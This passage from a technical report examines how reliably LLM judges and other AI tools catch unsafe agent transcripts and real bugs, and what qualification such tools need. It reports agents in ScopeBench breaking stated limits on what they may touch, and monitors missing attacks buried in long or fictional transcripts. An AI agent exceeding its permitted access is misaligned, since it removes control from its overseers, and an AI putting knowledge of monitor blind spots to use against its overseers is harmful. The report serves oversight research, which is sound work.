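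The balance between misses and false alarms also changes with the prompt and the subject. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models against human rights standards, three of four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, whichever prompt they received. One of them, Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when its prompt contained no examples, and about five when it did. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognise explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge's good score on violent content therefore cannot support a claim about its accuracy on financial advice.

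### Judges that read agents' transcripts

*ScopeBench* (2026) comes closest to the running example. It gives AI agents web-security tasks that they can finish only by breaking stated limits on what they may touch. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 5 searches the transcript of each run for violations at an average cost of $0.23, so 20,000 transcripts would cost about $4,600.

Five people independently labelled 100 runs, and their majority found violations in 74. The judge flagged all 74 but also 9 of the other 26, a false alarm rate of 35 per cent. The labellers' agreement had a kappa of 0.64, and they were unanimous on only 68 runs. The judge matched 67 of those 68 verdicts. At least one labeller had also marked a violation in eight of the nine false alarms, so some of the judge's apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as a violation.

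The developers had access to these 100 runs while they built the judge, so the result is not an independent test. In a second test, an expert who could not see the judge's verdicts labelled 50 new runs that it had flagged and 50 that it had not. The expert found 36 violations, all among the flagged runs. After adjusting for the sampling, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 100 per cent and specificity at 90.5 per cent.

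The perfect sensitivity is uncertain because the expert read only 50 unflagged runs. Finding no violations in those runs is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with violations in up to 5.8 per cent of all unflagged runs. The full study had 882 unflagged runs, so the judge could have missed up to about 51 violations. It flagged 331 runs, of which about 238 were genuine violations if the audit is representative. The judge could then have missed as many as 18 per cent of all genuine violations. If the expert had read about 100 unflagged runs and found no violations, that upper limit would have fallen to about 10 per cent.

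ScopeBench also includes a check of its judge that needs no human labels. In 46 runs, the agent obtained a secret code that it could reach only by breaking the rules, but did not submit it. The judge flagged all 46. This is solid evidence that the judge detects one conspicuous kind of violation, but weaker evidence that it detects subtle ones.

Labellers can disagree widely about agents' transcripts, which limits how low a miss rate any test can show. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people labelled 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe and agreed on 128 of them (80 per cent). A GPT-5.4 judge agreed with individual labellers 78 per cent of the time, and it disagreed with both labellers on 19 of the 128 runs. These figures measure only agreement, so they don't separate misses from false alarms.

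Inserting known faults into correct runs avoids the dispute over labels. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, did this with a simulated customer-support agent, producing 400 runs with exact labels. One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of runs with four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It could not have detected these faults, because its input was identical to the input from the correct run, and it flagged the same share of the correct runs.

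Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the original correct runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones. For these four faults, the difference was zero. A triage tool that reads only a model's final answer would have the same weakness when the unsafe act happened halfway through the transcript.

A tool can also fail to act on a problem that its model has noticed. *Catching One in Five* describes an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the automated quality gate caught none. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the gate's underlying model noted suspected bugs in 125, but the notes had no effect because the gate could fail a conversation only for a technical breakdown or a violation of a fixed rule. Although this result is not a good measure of the model's accuracy, it shows that a qualification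 test has to cover the whole tool, from the transcript going in to the decision to close it.

### Triage of bug warnings

Studies of static-analysis warnings often report the share of real bugs that the tool dismissed, which is the most important number for qualification. The table compares selected results from Du and colleagues, whose Tencent alarms included 105 real bugs, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, whose Android warnings included 40 real bugs.

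| Test set | Tool | Accuracy | Real bugs dismissed | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | LLM4PFA with Qwen-3-Coder | 94% | 21% | 98% |
| Tencent | LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 12% | 94% |
| Tencent | Claude Opus 4, step-by-step prompt | 42% | 6% | 25% |
| Tencent | LineVul, an older trained classifier | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Android | BugLens with GPT-5.5 | 76.5% | 35% | 79% |
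| Android | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 73% | 45% | 78% |
| Android | Codex, told to avoid misses | 76% | 28% | 77% |
| Android | Evident with GPT-5.5 | 71% | 0% | 64% |

LLM4PFA combines an LLM with conventional analysis to work out whether the program could follow the path in the alarm. It was slightly more accurate with Qwen-3-Coder than with Claude Opus 4, but it dismissed nearly twice as many real bugs. Plain prompting of Claude Opus 4 dismissed the fewest real bugs but left developers with three-quarters of the false alarms. LineVul dismissed every alarm and was 76 per cent accurate because 76 per cent of the alarms were false.

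The Tencent alarms came from the company's routine work, so they closely resemble those such a tool would handle in practice. Reviewers labelled them in two rounds, but the paper gives no rate of agreement between the reviewers. Du and colleagues excluded alarms the reviewers could not settle, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. They suggest that LLM4PFA with DeepSeek-R1, which dismissed about 15 of the 105 real bugs (14 per cent), could replace at least one round of review. That is reasonable if a person still examines every alarm the tool dismisses, because those bugs would otherwise be missed.

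In the Android test, telling Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to be cautious reduced the number of bugs it dismissed from 18 to 11 and added only one false alarm, but 11 of 40 is still far too many. Evident dismissed none. Its LLM prepares a small program for each warning, and a conventional analyser makes the decision. A project that chose by accuracy would have rejected Evident, the safest of the four tools run with GPT-5.5, because its overall accuracy was the lowest.

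Zero misses in 40 cases supports a miss rate below about 7 per cent, but only for similar warnings, because 39 of the 40 bugs came from a single detector. The labels came from earlier papers and further manual checks. Human labels in this field can be wrong, since Evident flagged a confirmed vulnerability that an earlier manual review had overlooked.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) warns that data leakage, where a classifier has prior information about the test cases, has inflated the results of some earlier alarm classifiers. To guard against this, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) labelled 704 warnings across four datasets themselves in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Accuracy ranged from 61 to 95 per cent for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B.

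Accuracy is hard to interpret here without knowing what a trivial tool, one that gives every warning the same answer, would score. In one dataset, 62 per cent of the warnings were false alarms, so dismissing every warning would have been 62 per cent accurate. The three models scored between 61 and 68 per cent. In another dataset, 85 per cent of the warnings were real, so keeping every warning would have been 85 per cent accurate. The models scored between 83 and 91 per cent.

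Deshapriya and colleagues treat false alarms as the positive class, so their recall measures the share of false alarms a model removed, not the share of real problems it kept. Two of them checked 115 labels together and initially disagreed on three. That is 97 per cent agreement, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.65 because nearly all the warnings were real. Many of the warnings concerned style, such as missing comments or inconsistent indentation, so the results are weak evidence about safety-critical bugs.

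### Which uses could these results support?

The table compares the judges that have enough published data with the triage tool's draft limits. At 95 per cent confidence, those limits are a miss rate below 1 per cent in attack tests and below 10 per cent in flattery tests, with at most 3 per cent false alarms.

| Test | Misses among unsafe cases | Upper limit on miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
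| *Remembering More, Risking More*, answers with memory | 2 of 177 | 4% | 17% |
| *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, trained classifier | About 7 of 270 | 5% | 16% |
| *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* | 19 of 240 | 11% | 9% |
| *ScopeBench*, expert's audit | 0 of 36 | 18% | 10% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | About 26 of 194 | 18% | 13% |

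No judge meets the limit for attack tests. Even a judge with a perfect score would need to be tested on 299 unsafe cases to meet it, and none of these tests had that many. The first two judges would meet the 10 per cent limit on misses, but only for material like that in their tests, and neither study tested for flattery. Both judges far exceed the limit on false alarms.

The false alarm limit is the easier one to relax, since it only saves reviewers' time. At a false alarm rate of 16 per cent, the judge would wrongly flag about 3,200 of the 19,900 safe transcripts. Reading them would take about 265 hours, compared with 1,670 hours for the whole set. A developer could reasonably accept the extra reading in return for a low miss rate.

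For mild behaviours, a developer could plausibly use a judge of this kind to choose which transcripts people read, after repeating the published test on its own transcripts. For attack tests, the results support using a judge to put the most worrying transcripts first, with people still reading the rest. Judges with known error rates can also help developers estimate how often a behaviour occurs, provided they correct for misses and false alarms.

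Filters that let an LLM decide which bug warnings to dismiss are not ready to close warnings that no one has read in safety-critical code. The best at removing false alarms still dismissed at least 12 per cent of the real bugs. Evident's result is good enough to justify a larger test on a project's own warnings. For certifying tools, there is no miss rate to compare with any limit. A reviewer can use the flaws an LLM finds in a safety argument, but an LLM finding no flaws is not yet evidence that the argument is sound.

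## Can human review or an independent check remove the need for qualification?

Under DO-178C, ISO 26262 and EASA's proposed filter, a tool needs little or no qualification if a separate check reliably catches its errors. For an AI-based tool, that check could be a person, a second model or a small program that tests each output. People and second models tend to miss some of the same cases as the tool, so they help less than a project team might expect. A small program can rule out a class of errors, but only if engineers can state exactly what a correct output is.

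### Human review and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the tool did not flag. Errors of omission matter most for a triage tool because its dangerous mistakes are failures to flag a problem.

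Measured rates of human reviewers following wrong advice vary widely. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI advice that was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong advice reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The paper also cites a study in which incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had recognised unaided.

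Pathology experts did much better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent) and corrected their own error after good advice in 29. The 7 per cent understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared samples from the US Military Academy and the general public, measured only errors of commission and found rates of 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other.

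Tan cites a review which found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they held favourable views of AI. A review form that requires a written reason only when the reviewer overrules the tool could therefore let more misses through.

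Suppose the developer in the running example has people read all 19,500 closed transcripts that the tool marked "safe". Only 20 are unsafe, so at five minutes per transcript, a reviewer would encounter one about every 81 hours of reading on average. If reviewers recognise 95 per cent of unsafe transcripts without seeing the tool's label, but only 60 per cent when they see them marked "safe", they will find 12 of the 20 instead of 19.

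Hiding the tool's mark until reviewers have decided should help, because people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The developer can also mix flagged and closed transcripts, add some that are known to be unsafe, and count how many of these the reviewers catch. Reading every transcript saves no labour, so most developers would do this only for a sample, and the tool would still need qualification.

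### The competence shadow

Automation bias concerns a person's response to a particular answer. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, proposes a broader effect, in which an AI's draft narrows what a safety engineer thinks about at all. The theory, published in March 2026, concerns hazard analysis, where engineers list the ways a system could cause harm. It has four mechanisms:

- **Scope framing:** the draft sets the categories in which the engineer thinks. For a robot that cares for elderly people, an AI might list collisions and mechanical failures but leave out hazards specific to residents with dementia.
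- **Attention allocation:** the engineer spends most of the time checking what the AI found, which leaves little for what it missed.
- **Confidence asymmetry:** the engineer doubts a hazard that the AI did not list and may drop it.
- **Time compression:** managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

Siddique assigns each mechanism a number. Framing leaves 80 per cent of the possible hazards within reach, 30 per cent of the effort goes to independent search, engineers keep 70 per cent of the findings that the AI lacks, and the schedule shrinks to 60 per cent. Multiplied together, these leave the engineer with about 10 per cent of their normal ability to find hazards that the AI missed. If the engineer alone would find 85 per cent of all hazards and the AI finds 65 per cent, the expected result when the engineer reviews the AI's draft is:

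0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The engineer would therefore do better without the AI. Siddique calculates results for four ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | One analyst does all the work | 85% |
| Serial dependency | The AI writes a draft and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three people and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
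| Tool augmentation | People do the safety reasoning, and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | A person does a full analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique acknowledges that these percentages follow from assumed values, which nobody has yet measured in safety engineering. The measured evidence behind the theory comes from other work, such as a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This result supports the general idea but not any of the four numbers.

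The assumption about attention has the largest effect. With no shadow, the engineer and the AI would together find 95 per cent of the hazards. The shadow lowers that by 27 points, and attention allocation accounts for 17 of them. Reviewing a draft is worse than working alone only if the engineer keeps less than about 67 per cent of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. That seems plausible for a rushed review but much less so for a careful one.

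The comparison also favours independent analysis because it uses three people. Under the same assumption about shared blind spots, three people without the AI would find almost as many hazards as three people with it, so nearly all of the gain comes from the extra analysts. Siddique states that serial dependency becomes safe once the AI finds 74 per cent of the hazards, but the paper's formula gives about 84 per cent.

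The ranking is still useful as a hypothesis, particularly for a certifying tool that reviews an assurance case. A team can ask its reviewer to list the flaws in the argument before seeing the AI's list. This adds little work if a person was going to review the case anyway.

### Qualifying the workflow

Siddique concludes that projects should qualify workflows instead of tools. An assessor would ask which arrangement the team used for each activity, whether the AI is accurate enough for it, and which findings came from people. Siddique argues that existing standards are based on whether an output is correct and whether people would catch an error. A plausible list of hazards may contain no wrong entries but still discourage the reviewer from looking for a missing one. A hazard table that reflects independent thought can therefore look identical to a lightly edited AI draft.

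This is a good reason to examine the workflow, but it does not make tool qualification unnecessary. Siddique's formulas take the AI's detection rate as an input, and someone has to measure that rate on known cases. The existing schemes also take more account of the workflow than Siddique suggests, since aviation grants credit for one stated use and the automotive detection rating depends on what happens after the tool has run. An incomplete list counts as a tool error if the tool operational requirements set a limit on omissions. No person takes part in handling the 19,500 closed transcripts, so they involve no collaboration to assess.

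A project can measure the miss rates of both the tool and the whole workflow. Suppose the triage tool flags 80 of the 100 unsafe transcripts, but reviewers read its short summaries instead of the full text and dismiss eight of the 80 as harmless. The tool's miss rate is 20 per cent and the workflow's is 28 per cent. The developer needs the workflow's rate to judge how much unsafe behaviour gets through, and the tool's rate to decide whether to improve the tool or the review.

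### A second model as the check

A second AI judge is cheaper than a human reviewer and doesn't get tired, but research on language models gives strong reasons to doubt that two judges' errors would be independent. If they were independent and each judge missed 10 per cent of unsafe transcripts, only 1 per cent would be missed by both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the study of more than 350 models that Tan cites. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. This figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't be used directly to calculate a joint miss rate. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

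Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. When they had nine models judge other models' answers, the judges gave models that resembled them higher scores than accuracy alone would explain. Kim and colleagues suggest this happens because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. A developer that tests its model with a closely related one therefore risks getting a score that is too high.

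The effect on misses depends on the correlation between the two judges' errors, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If each judge has a miss rate of m, the probability that both miss an unsafe transcript is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Two later studies give values for ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

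| Correlation of errors | Where the value comes from | Both judges miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independence | 1.0% |
| 0.39 | Kohli | 4.5% |
| 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues | 6.0% |
| 1 | Identical errors | 10.0% |

On these figures, the joint miss rate is about five or six times what it would be if the errors were independent. The judges in Hossain and colleagues' study were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong in 64 per cent of cases. Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli's nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Neither study measured missed unsafe transcripts, so a developer has to measure the correlation on its own cases.

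In the running example, the triage tool misses 20 of the 100 unsafe transcripts. A second judge with the same miss rate would reduce the misses to four if its errors were independent of the tool's, but only to 13 if the correlation were 0.56. In the correlated case, the second judge would catch seven of the tool's 20 misses, which is worthwhile but far below the high confidence in error detection that ISO 26262 requires before it waives qualification.

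A weaker judge that differs more from the first can sometimes help as much as a second leading model. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which were wrong about a third of the time. If the second judge missed 34 per cent of unsafe transcripts, the joint miss rate would be 4.4 per cent, lower than with a second leading model. But on pairs from a safety dataset the correlation was 0.17, which raises the joint miss rate to 5.8 per cent and removes most of the advantage. A judge that is wrong so often would probably also raise many false alarms.

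A developer can still use two judges if it treats them as a single tool. It would run the pair on known unsafe cases and count a miss whenever both judges close a transcript. It could then qualify the pair on that result without assuming the judges are independent.

### Tests written by a second model

A second model can also write tests for a program to run, which gives reviewers more to inspect than a verdict. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, studied this in October 2026 with AI agents that write software. A "builder" agent received a specification, wrote a program and tested it. A "verifier" then wrote its own tests in a fresh context, without access to the builder's conversation or tests. It worked first from the specification alone and then with the code as well. The researchers measured how many of 46 deliberately inserted faults each set of tests detected, averaged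 over five runs:

| Author of the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh context | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from another company | 85.1% |

The builder's programs were correct in every run, but its tests left gaps. In one service, it correctly tied payment-retry keys to the user but didn't test this, so its tests would still have passed if a later change had tied the keys to the login session. A fresh context helped, but using a different company's model added nothing. The study used only one model from each company, so it can't separate the effect of the provider from the ability of the model.

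Between 0.7 and 2.3 per cent of the verifier's tests rejected correct behaviour. A defect in the researchers' own test software did more harm, because it made many valid tests fail on every program. Used as a release gate, the full set of tests from the same-model verifier blocked 14 of 15 correct programs, and still blocked eight after the researchers fixed the defect. The study could not measure how often the gate would stop a faulty program, because the builder never produced one. Anyone who relies on such a gate therefore has to establish that the tests are good and qualify the software that runs them.

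### Small programs that check each output

An independent checker is a separate program that tests each output against an exact rule, regardless of how the AI produced it. Such a checker works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check.

SAT solvers, for example, search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Engineers can encode a piece of code so that any solution to the formula represents a case in which the code divides by zero. If the solver finds a solution, a short program can confirm it by substituting the values into the formula. If the solver reports that no solution exists, it can supply a certificate, a list of small logical steps ending in a contradiction. A checker then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Tan notes that researchers have formally verified some of these checkers.

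A sound checker never accepts an invalid certificate, even if the solver that produced it is large and buggy or is an LLM. A bad solver may fail to produce a valid certificate, but that only wastes time. The safety of the result depends on the checker, so the project qualifies the checker and can leave the AI unqualified. The checker is also much easier to qualify than an LLM because it is small and follows written rules. The program that translates the code into a formula needs to be qualified too, since a valid proof of the wrong formula doesn't verify the code.

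Tan builds this idea into a framework that assigns a form of assurance to each unit of engineering work. The AI's output may be admitted based on a deterministic check, or on a statistical test where similar cases recur and trusted labels exist. Elsewhere, an authorised person decides whether to admit the output, an established conventional tool does the work, or people do it without AI.

In October 2026, Tan reported applying the framework to the structural analysis of a section of wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. The analysis had 17 units of work. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generates the spar's geometry. Six units used established tools such as a mesh generator and a stress solver. In the other ten, a person made the decision or approved the AI's draft.

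The checker ran the AI's program, reloaded the resulting model in a fresh process and made 23 checks on features such as its outline, holes, stiffeners and surface areas. Tan had already tried the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs, and it gave the expected answer each time. The AI's program passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. One success is almost no evidence of how often the AI would succeed again, but the argument doesn't depend on that rate, because the checker would have rejected geometry that broke the rules.

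### When the rule does not capture the requirement

A sound checker guarantees only that an output meets the written rule, and the rule may not capture what the engineers need. For example, calculated stress can keep rising at certain points as engineers refine the mesh, the grid of small elements used for the calculation. In Tan's study, the approved rule allowed for this where the spar is clamped but not at the tip, where the load enters. The peak stress at the tip rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals on the finest mesh.

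Even the higher figure was little more than half of the permitted 469 megapascals, so it would have passed a simple comparison. But the rule also required the result to be stable to within 5 per cent, and it was not, so the question went to an engineer. Here the gap in the rule led to a referral, but a gap elsewhere could just as easily lead to a false pass.

Tan gives a formula for when such a gate improves on the existing process. If the checker is sound, and rejected cases go to a process as good as the old one, the change in the probability of a correct result is:

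share admitted × (old error rate on admitted cases − share of admitted cases that meet the rule but not the requirement)

Suppose the gate admits 80 per cent of designs and people would have got 3 per cent of those wrong. If 1 per cent of the admitted designs meet the rule but not the requirement, the gate lowers the overall error rate by 1.6 percentage points, but if 5 per cent do, it raises the error rate by the same amount. The AI's reliability enters the formula only through the share of designs admitted, so whether the gate helps depends on the quality of the rule.

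Sion and April reach a similar conclusion. They use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people need and what the specification states. Verification cannot close this gap, but it can reveal parts of it. The verifiers that began from the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91 per cent of runs, but none raised the question of whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which the specification also left open. Tan warns that if people review only the parts that the checker does not cover, nobody examines anything that falls outside both.

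### Which tools can a checker cover?

A checker can verify a triage tool's decision to close a finding when that decision amounts to an exact claim. For example, an AI can supply a proof that a divisor is never zero to close a division-by-zero warning, and a proof checker can test the proof. In the Android trial, Evident works in a related way because a conventional analyser makes the final decision. The analyser then needs qualification, as does any AI-written code its decision depends on.

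The checks on a certifying tool's output may cover only some of the possible errors. A program can confirm that every claim in an assurance case links to some evidence and that the argument is not circular, but it cannot confirm that the evidence supports the claim. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI hazard-analysis tool with eight rule-based checks for faults such as vague wording and missing links. The tool also creates a slot for each way each control action could be unsafe, and the AI must fill every slot or explain why it does not apply. However, the AI itself lists the controllers, and if it omits one, the tool creates no slots for that controller and the checks can still pass.

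AI judges that score open-ended behaviour are the hardest tools to cover with human review or an independent check, because nobody has an exact rule for "unsafe" or "flattering". When a judge flags a transcript, it can quote the offending passage, and a reviewer can confirm the problem in a minute. But no excerpt can show that a whole transcript is safe, so checking a transcript the judge has passed means reading all of it, which is the work the judge was meant to save. A program that could do this reliably would be doing the judge's job, so it would need qualification too.

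Some parts of the task have exact rules. For the 2,000 transcripts that test for attacks on a power grid, a program can flag every run in which the system contacted a forbidden address or issued a banned command, provided the logs are complete. The developer can qualify that program by conventional means and rely on it for those violations. The program would not detect a system that explains in ordinary prose how to disable a substation, so the developer still has to measure how often the judge misses violations that the rules don't cover.

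## What happens to a qualification when the model changes?

A qualification covers one version of a tool in one stated use. When either changes, the user has to show that the existing evidence still applies or collect new evidence. With a learned tool, this usually means repeating the accuracy test, because nobody can predict which verdicts retraining will change.

### The three cases in DO-330

DO-330 covers reuse in a section on previously qualified tools. Pothon describes three cases:

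- **Unchanged reuse:** the user keeps the same version, operational requirements, data and environment, and needs the same level or a less strict one. The qualification carries over.
- **Changed environment:** the tool stays the same but runs somewhere new, such as an upgraded workstation. The user shows that the environment in which the tool was tested still represents the one where it runs, and reviews the operational checks. The tool's developer doesn't need to take part.
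- **Changed tool:** an impact analysis identifies which verification activities the project must repeat.

The FAA applies the same logic to verification tools that may keep their DO-178B qualification. The user analyses the impact of any change to the tool or its environment, then reverifies the tool under the old process or requalifies it under DO-330.

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, stresses that the burden of proof is on the applicant. If the applicant can't show that a new environment is equivalent, the old qualification no longer holds. A change of any size matters if it affects the relationship between the tool's outputs and the objectives for which the project claims credit. One reworded sentence in a triage tool's prompt can therefore matter more than a move to a new data centre.

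### What can change in a learned tool

A learned tool has more parts that can change than a coverage analyser, and a supplier controls several of them. The last column of the table gives the DO-330 case that fits best.

| What changes | Who can change it | Closest DO-330 case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through retraining or a switch to a less precise copy that is cheaper to run | Supplier, or a developer that hosts the model | Changed tool |
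| Prompt, including any hidden instructions the supplier adds | Developer or supplier | Changed tool |
| Reference material the tool looks up, such as a list of banned actions | Developer | Changed tool |
| Sampling settings, which control how random the output is | Developer or supplier | Changed tool |
| Serving software and hardware | Whoever hosts the model | Changed environment |
| Availability, when a supplier withdraws a version | Supplier | Changed tool, once the developer picks a replacement |

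Serving software deserves more attention here than it gets for conventional tools, because it can change an LLM's answers even if the weights stay the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went undetected for weeks. In the same year, the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with altered system prompts in three incidents, which its developer blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. The verdicts of a triage tool built on either service could have changed without any action by its user.

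### Why impact analysis does not work on weights

Impact analysis depends on the structure of a program. If a vendor corrects the routine that a static analyser uses for floating-point division, engineers can list the functions that call the routine and the requirements those functions implement. They repeat the tests for those requirements and keep the rest of the evidence, because the code it covers has not changed.

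Fine-tuning an LLM, which means training it further on new examples, typically changes all its weights, and every verdict depends on them. The model has no separate function for recognising deception that engineers could leave alone while they improve something else. Even slight fine-tuning can shift a model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, fine-tuned small open models on ordinary conversations, in some cases for a single step, then sent them only the letter "x". A statistical test could still detect the change in the probabilities for the first word of the reply.

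Such a small shift may not change any verdicts, but the developer has to run the cases to find out. Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, notes that these can occur even when average accuracy improves. Its training method reduces them, but only those who train the model can use it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that would identify negative flips in LLMs without checking the new answers, and found none that worked universally. A developer therefore can't retest only the transcripts that look most at risk.

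Impact analysis still works for the conventional parts of the tool. If a programmer changes the code that rejects transcripts over 30,000 words, engineers can trace the effect as usual. A change of weights also leaves much of the original qualification valid, including the definition of "unsafe", the limits on each error rate and the labelling procedure. The developer mainly has to repeat the final test.

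### How far verdicts move between versions

The largest published shifts between model versions are big enough to invalidate any cut-off set for the earlier version. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave the same submissions to earlier and later versions of two LLMs acting as peer reviewers. The acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Opus (183 submissions) and by 53 points for Gemini (60 submissions). Running the same version again changed the verdict on five papers at most, so variation between runs can't explain the fall.

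If "accept" corresponds to closing a transcript, those updates changed the tool in the safer direction, since the newer versions would have sent more transcripts to people. The next update could do the opposite. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of AI essay markers and found that severity shifted in all five comparisons, with no consistent direction, even within one model family. Agreement in scoring, measured by a weighted kappa, rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6.

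Users also cannot assume that a newer or larger judge is better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. The only step between consecutive models that brought a robust gain was from the smallest Qwen3 judge (1.7 billion parameters) to the 4-billion-parameter one.

### Two versions with the same number of misses

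A developer runs the old and new versions of the triage tool on the same 1,000 transcripts, all known to be unsafe. Each version misses 100.

| | New version flags | New version closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flagged | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Old version closed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Both versions miss 10 per cent of the transcripts, but 60 of the new version's misses are transcripts that the old version caught. These negative flips are 6.7 per cent of the 900 transcripts the old version got right.

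Equal totals don't prove that the versions are equally good. Only the transcripts on which they disagree tell the developer anything about the difference. If b transcripts are new misses, c are newly caught and n is the total, the standard error of the difference in miss rate is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is √120 / 1,000, or about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95 per cent range is about 2.1 points either way. The new version's miss rate on unsafe transcripts could plausibly be 2 percentage points higher or lower than the old one's. Narrowing the range to one point either way would take about 4,600 unsafe transcripts with the same rate of disagreement. The developer should also run the old version twice, because some of the 120 changed labels may come from ordinary variation between runs.

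The total can also hide a serious change in one category. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 transcripts contain an attack buried in a long, harmless conversation. If the old version missed 5 of those and the new one misses 45, the miss rate for buried attacks rises from 5 to 45 per cent. The overall miss rate stays at 10 per cent because the new version misses fewer attacks in the other transcripts.

When the model changes, precautions designed around the old version's weaknesses may no longer match those of the new one. If the old version often missed attacks disguised as fiction, the developer might have had people read every transcript that contained a story. With the new version, people may need to read long conversations instead. TQL-5 already requires an analysis of the tool's known problems, which the developer has to redo for each version.

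### Pinning the version

The simplest remedy is to avoid the change through version pinning, which fixes the exact model, prompt and settings so that the tool in use is the one the developer tested. Many suppliers offer dated versions of their models for this purpose, but the user has to trust the supplier not to change the model under the same name.

A developer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers has much stronger grounds for believing that the model hasn't changed. It can record a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do, and check it before each run. It also decides when to update the serving software and can keep the model after the supplier stops offering it. But it has to buy or rent the hardware, maintain the software and use only models whose weights are public. If a closed model has a much lower miss rate, using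 a fixed but weaker open model could leave more unsafe transcripts unread than an occasional unannounced update to the closed one would.

The supplier of a hosted model decides how long a pinned version stays available. According to *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. A developer can ignore new releases until the supplier withdraws the pinned version, but should prepare the test for its replacement before then.

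### Detecting a change behind an interface

A developer that relies on a hosted model can test whether the model has changed. The cheapest method compares log probabilities. An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x", requested a single token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities from two periods. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method randomly shuffles the samples between the two periods to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

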